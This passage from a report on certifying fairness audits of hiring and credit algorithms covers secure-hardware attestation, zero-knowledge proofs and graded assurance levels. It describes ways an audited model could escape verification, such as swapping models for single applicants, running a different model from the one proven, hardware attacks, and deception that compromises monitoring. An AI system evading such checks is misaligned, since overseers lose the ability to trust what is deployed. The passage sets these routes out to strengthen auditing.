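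This check needs only a fairly small sample. Suppose the model in use and the audited model would disagree on 5% of applicants. With 60 applications, the chance of finding at least one disagreement is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. If they disagreed on only 1% of applicants, the auditor would need about 300 applications for the same chance. The check covers only past decisions, and it works only if the employer kept the inputs as well as the recommendations. The records should come from the employer, because a vendor that had switched models would have a reason to alter its own.

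### Hardware that signs the test result

Some vendors won't let an auditor copy their model, and some auditors won't reveal their test data in case the vendor trains on it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a solution that uses a "trusted execution environment", a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. An audit has five steps:

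1. The secure hardware starts a published program and signs a statement of which program is running.
2. The vendor and the auditor check this statement. The vendor then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and data.
3. The program runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. The record goes into a public log.
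5. When the model is in use, it runs in the same kind of hardware, which stops if the model's hash doesn't match the record. Each answer can carry a signed link to the audit result.

The last step would provide proof about the deployed model, which toolkits don't. An employer could see from the record that a recommendation came from the audited version, and an applicant could later use the same record in a complaint. The record wouldn't show whether the recruiter followed the recommendation.

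The prototype ran three standard tests on a language model with eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts per test. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on a similar processor without it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The secure version therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processor without the secure environment. They expect graphics processors with built-in security to reduce the overhead to about five times.

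Fitting the model into the secure memory also required compressing it. The compressed model got 51.4% of answers right on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, though part of the gap comes from other settings. The hardware can prove that the compressed model was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike. An auditor should therefore insist on testing the version that employers use.

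Everyone involved has to trust the hardware maker, which is Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make the result harder to forge, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, because compromising any one system would expose the model.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics instead of special hardware. It is a small file that convinces a checker that a computation gave a certain result, without revealing the secret inputs. The statement has the form

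$$C(x,w)=y$$

where $C$ is the computation, $x$ the public inputs, $w$ the secret ones and $y$ the public result. For a credit score, $w$ would include the model's parameters and $y$ would be the score. A company that used different parameters would have practically no chance of producing a file that passes the check.

Scaramuzza and colleagues built software to run audits of this kind. In their example, a bank has to prove that its credit scores come from the approved model:

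1. The bank converts the model into additions and multiplications and publishes a hash of the result. It also commits to a set of approved test inputs.
2. It sends the auditor a key for checking proofs.
3. It scores one approved input and generates a proof.
4. The auditor checks the proof, without seeing the model or the person's data.

They measured the costs on an ordinary workstation:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one prediction | Time to check it |
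|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula for census incomes | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds |
| Small neural network for German Credit | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Five image models | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 seconds | Not reported |

Proving the German Credit predictions for all 1,000 borrowers would take only about 12 minutes, although each proof takes about 110,000 times as long as the prediction itself. The German Credit network is also about a millionth of the size of the language model that Schnabl and colleagues used, so secure hardware could test it with little computation as well. For typical hiring and credit models, the computation required is therefore a weak objection to either method.

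The results for larger models need confirmation. The largest image model does 30 times as much arithmetic as the smallest, yet the proofs took almost the same time. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software pads all five computations to the same size, but they ran each model only once.

They also tried to save time by proving only a random share of the predictions. At a rate of one in 1,000, the German Credit network's average time per prediction was slightly lower than with no proofs. Each run had only 300 predictions, so the software most likely never selected one to prove. Over many predictions, the average at that rate should be about 0.7 milliseconds, which is still fast, but a company could then swap the model for a single applicant with little risk of getting caught.

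The method has other limits, most of which Scaramuzza and colleagues set out themselves:

- Each proof covers one prediction. Proofs about the fairness of a dataset are future work.
- The conversion rounds numbers, with errors of up to 0.1%, so a score very close to the cut-off could change sides.
- A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the kind of proof they used. They accept this because they expect the audit to matter for only five to ten years.
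- The proof concerns the model that the bank committed to. The bank could keep proving things about that model while running another one.

For the last problem, they suggest secure hardware or signed records of which model the company loads. A proof of what the approved model does therefore works best together with hardware that establishes that this model is the one running.

Other researchers have developed proofs of fairness itself. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), the provider commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that the gap between groups on that dataset is as small as a standard correction method would make it. *FairZK* (2025) instead calculates fairness without a dataset, from the model's parameters and some summary information about the inputs. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which is fast, but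 its result isn't an impact ratio for actual applicants.

### A valid proof of the wrong calculation

All of these techniques establish that somebody performed a stated calculation on stated inputs, but not that it was the right calculation. Pymetrics could have produced a valid cryptographic proof that a model passed the four-fifths rule on its bias group, and Black applicants could still have faced the gaps that researchers later found. A proof that the "gender" ratio in the German Credit data is 0.818 would also be valid, although the ratio compares two groups of men.

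In another example, Saparning's proposed permit, software scores a system on five dimensions and approves it if the lowest score reaches a threshold. One dimension is risk, defined as the expected probability and severity of harm, so the rule as written rejects a system if its risk is too low. The risk scale is presumably meant to run the other way, but software that followed the rule as written would still issue permits with valid signatures.

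Secrecy can make such mistakes harder to find. Outsiders found the wrong German Credit labels and the random scores in a New York audit because they could read a codebook and a description of the method. They could not have checked either the labels or the scores from a result and a proof alone.

At least one independent person should therefore see the data, what each column means and the reasons for the criteria before anyone seals them. The cryptography can then prevent later changes. If the vendor won't allow this even under a confidentiality agreement, a certifier should refuse to issue the certificate, however good the proofs are.

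### Would this standard price out small auditors?

A certifier who demanded all eight requirements in full could drive out the people who most need access to the market. An audit that costs $300,000 takes 0.3% of annual revenue for a vendor with $100 million, but 30% for one with $1 million. Journalists and university researchers often lack the money and access an audit requires. If only large firms could meet the standard, they would hold all the certificates, and the public might hear less about faulty systems than it does now.

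Drone makers have made a similar complaint, that qualification limits their choice of tools and holds back innovation. The Forum for Aeronautical Software replies that the process is less daunting than it looks, because most tools need to meet only the 14 objectives and many suppliers sell ready-made qualification packages. The Forum's members work with these standards, so they may underestimate the burden on newcomers. Still, a shared package would suit fairness toolkits. One group could publish test tables and expected answers for each version of Fairlearn, and every auditor could run them in minutes. Small firms can seek accreditation too, since ISO/IEC 17025 applies to laboratories regardless of the number of staff (ISO, 2017).

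Graded assurance is the more general answer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Rough cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test the system through an API, read selected documents, interview key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Rerun some of the company's tests, inspect logs and incidents, check that the tested model is the deployed one | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
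| 3, high | Examine any system or decision and monitor continuously for years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Inspect hardware and premises at short notice, with several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. The estimates are for companies that build the largest AI models, so they are a poor guide to the cost of auditing a résumé tool, whose model may fit on a laptop. The division of work is more useful. A small vendor could start with limited assurance, for which an auditor recalculates the ratios for each job and rescores 60 past applications. A vendor whose tool screens millions of people should have to provide more assurance.

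A certificate would need to state its assurance level prominently, because customers may see only the word "certified". The level describes the auditor's confidence in the finding, not the quality of the system, so an auditor can have high assurance that a tool is unfair.

Limited assurance is also a sensible first stage. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who finds signs of a material error in a limited engagement has to investigate until it is clear whether the error is real. A regulator could likewise use cheap checks for everyone and expensive ones where the cheap checks find a problem.

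Public-interest auditors mostly don't need to meet the certifier's standard, because they make a different kind of claim. A certifier tells people they can rely on a system, so a mistake could harm thousands of applicants who never learn of it. A journalist who reports a suspicious gap gives a regulator a reason to look, and the vendor can answer with better data. Gerchick and colleagues, for instance, exposed errors in New York's audits using only the published reports.

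False alarms can also damage a fair vendor. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication, but no influence over the conclusions. Outside researchers could easily do the same. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for researchers who audit in good faith and follow established practice. Such protection would probably do more than a cheaper toolkit to help a university team that risks a lawsuit or a blocked account.
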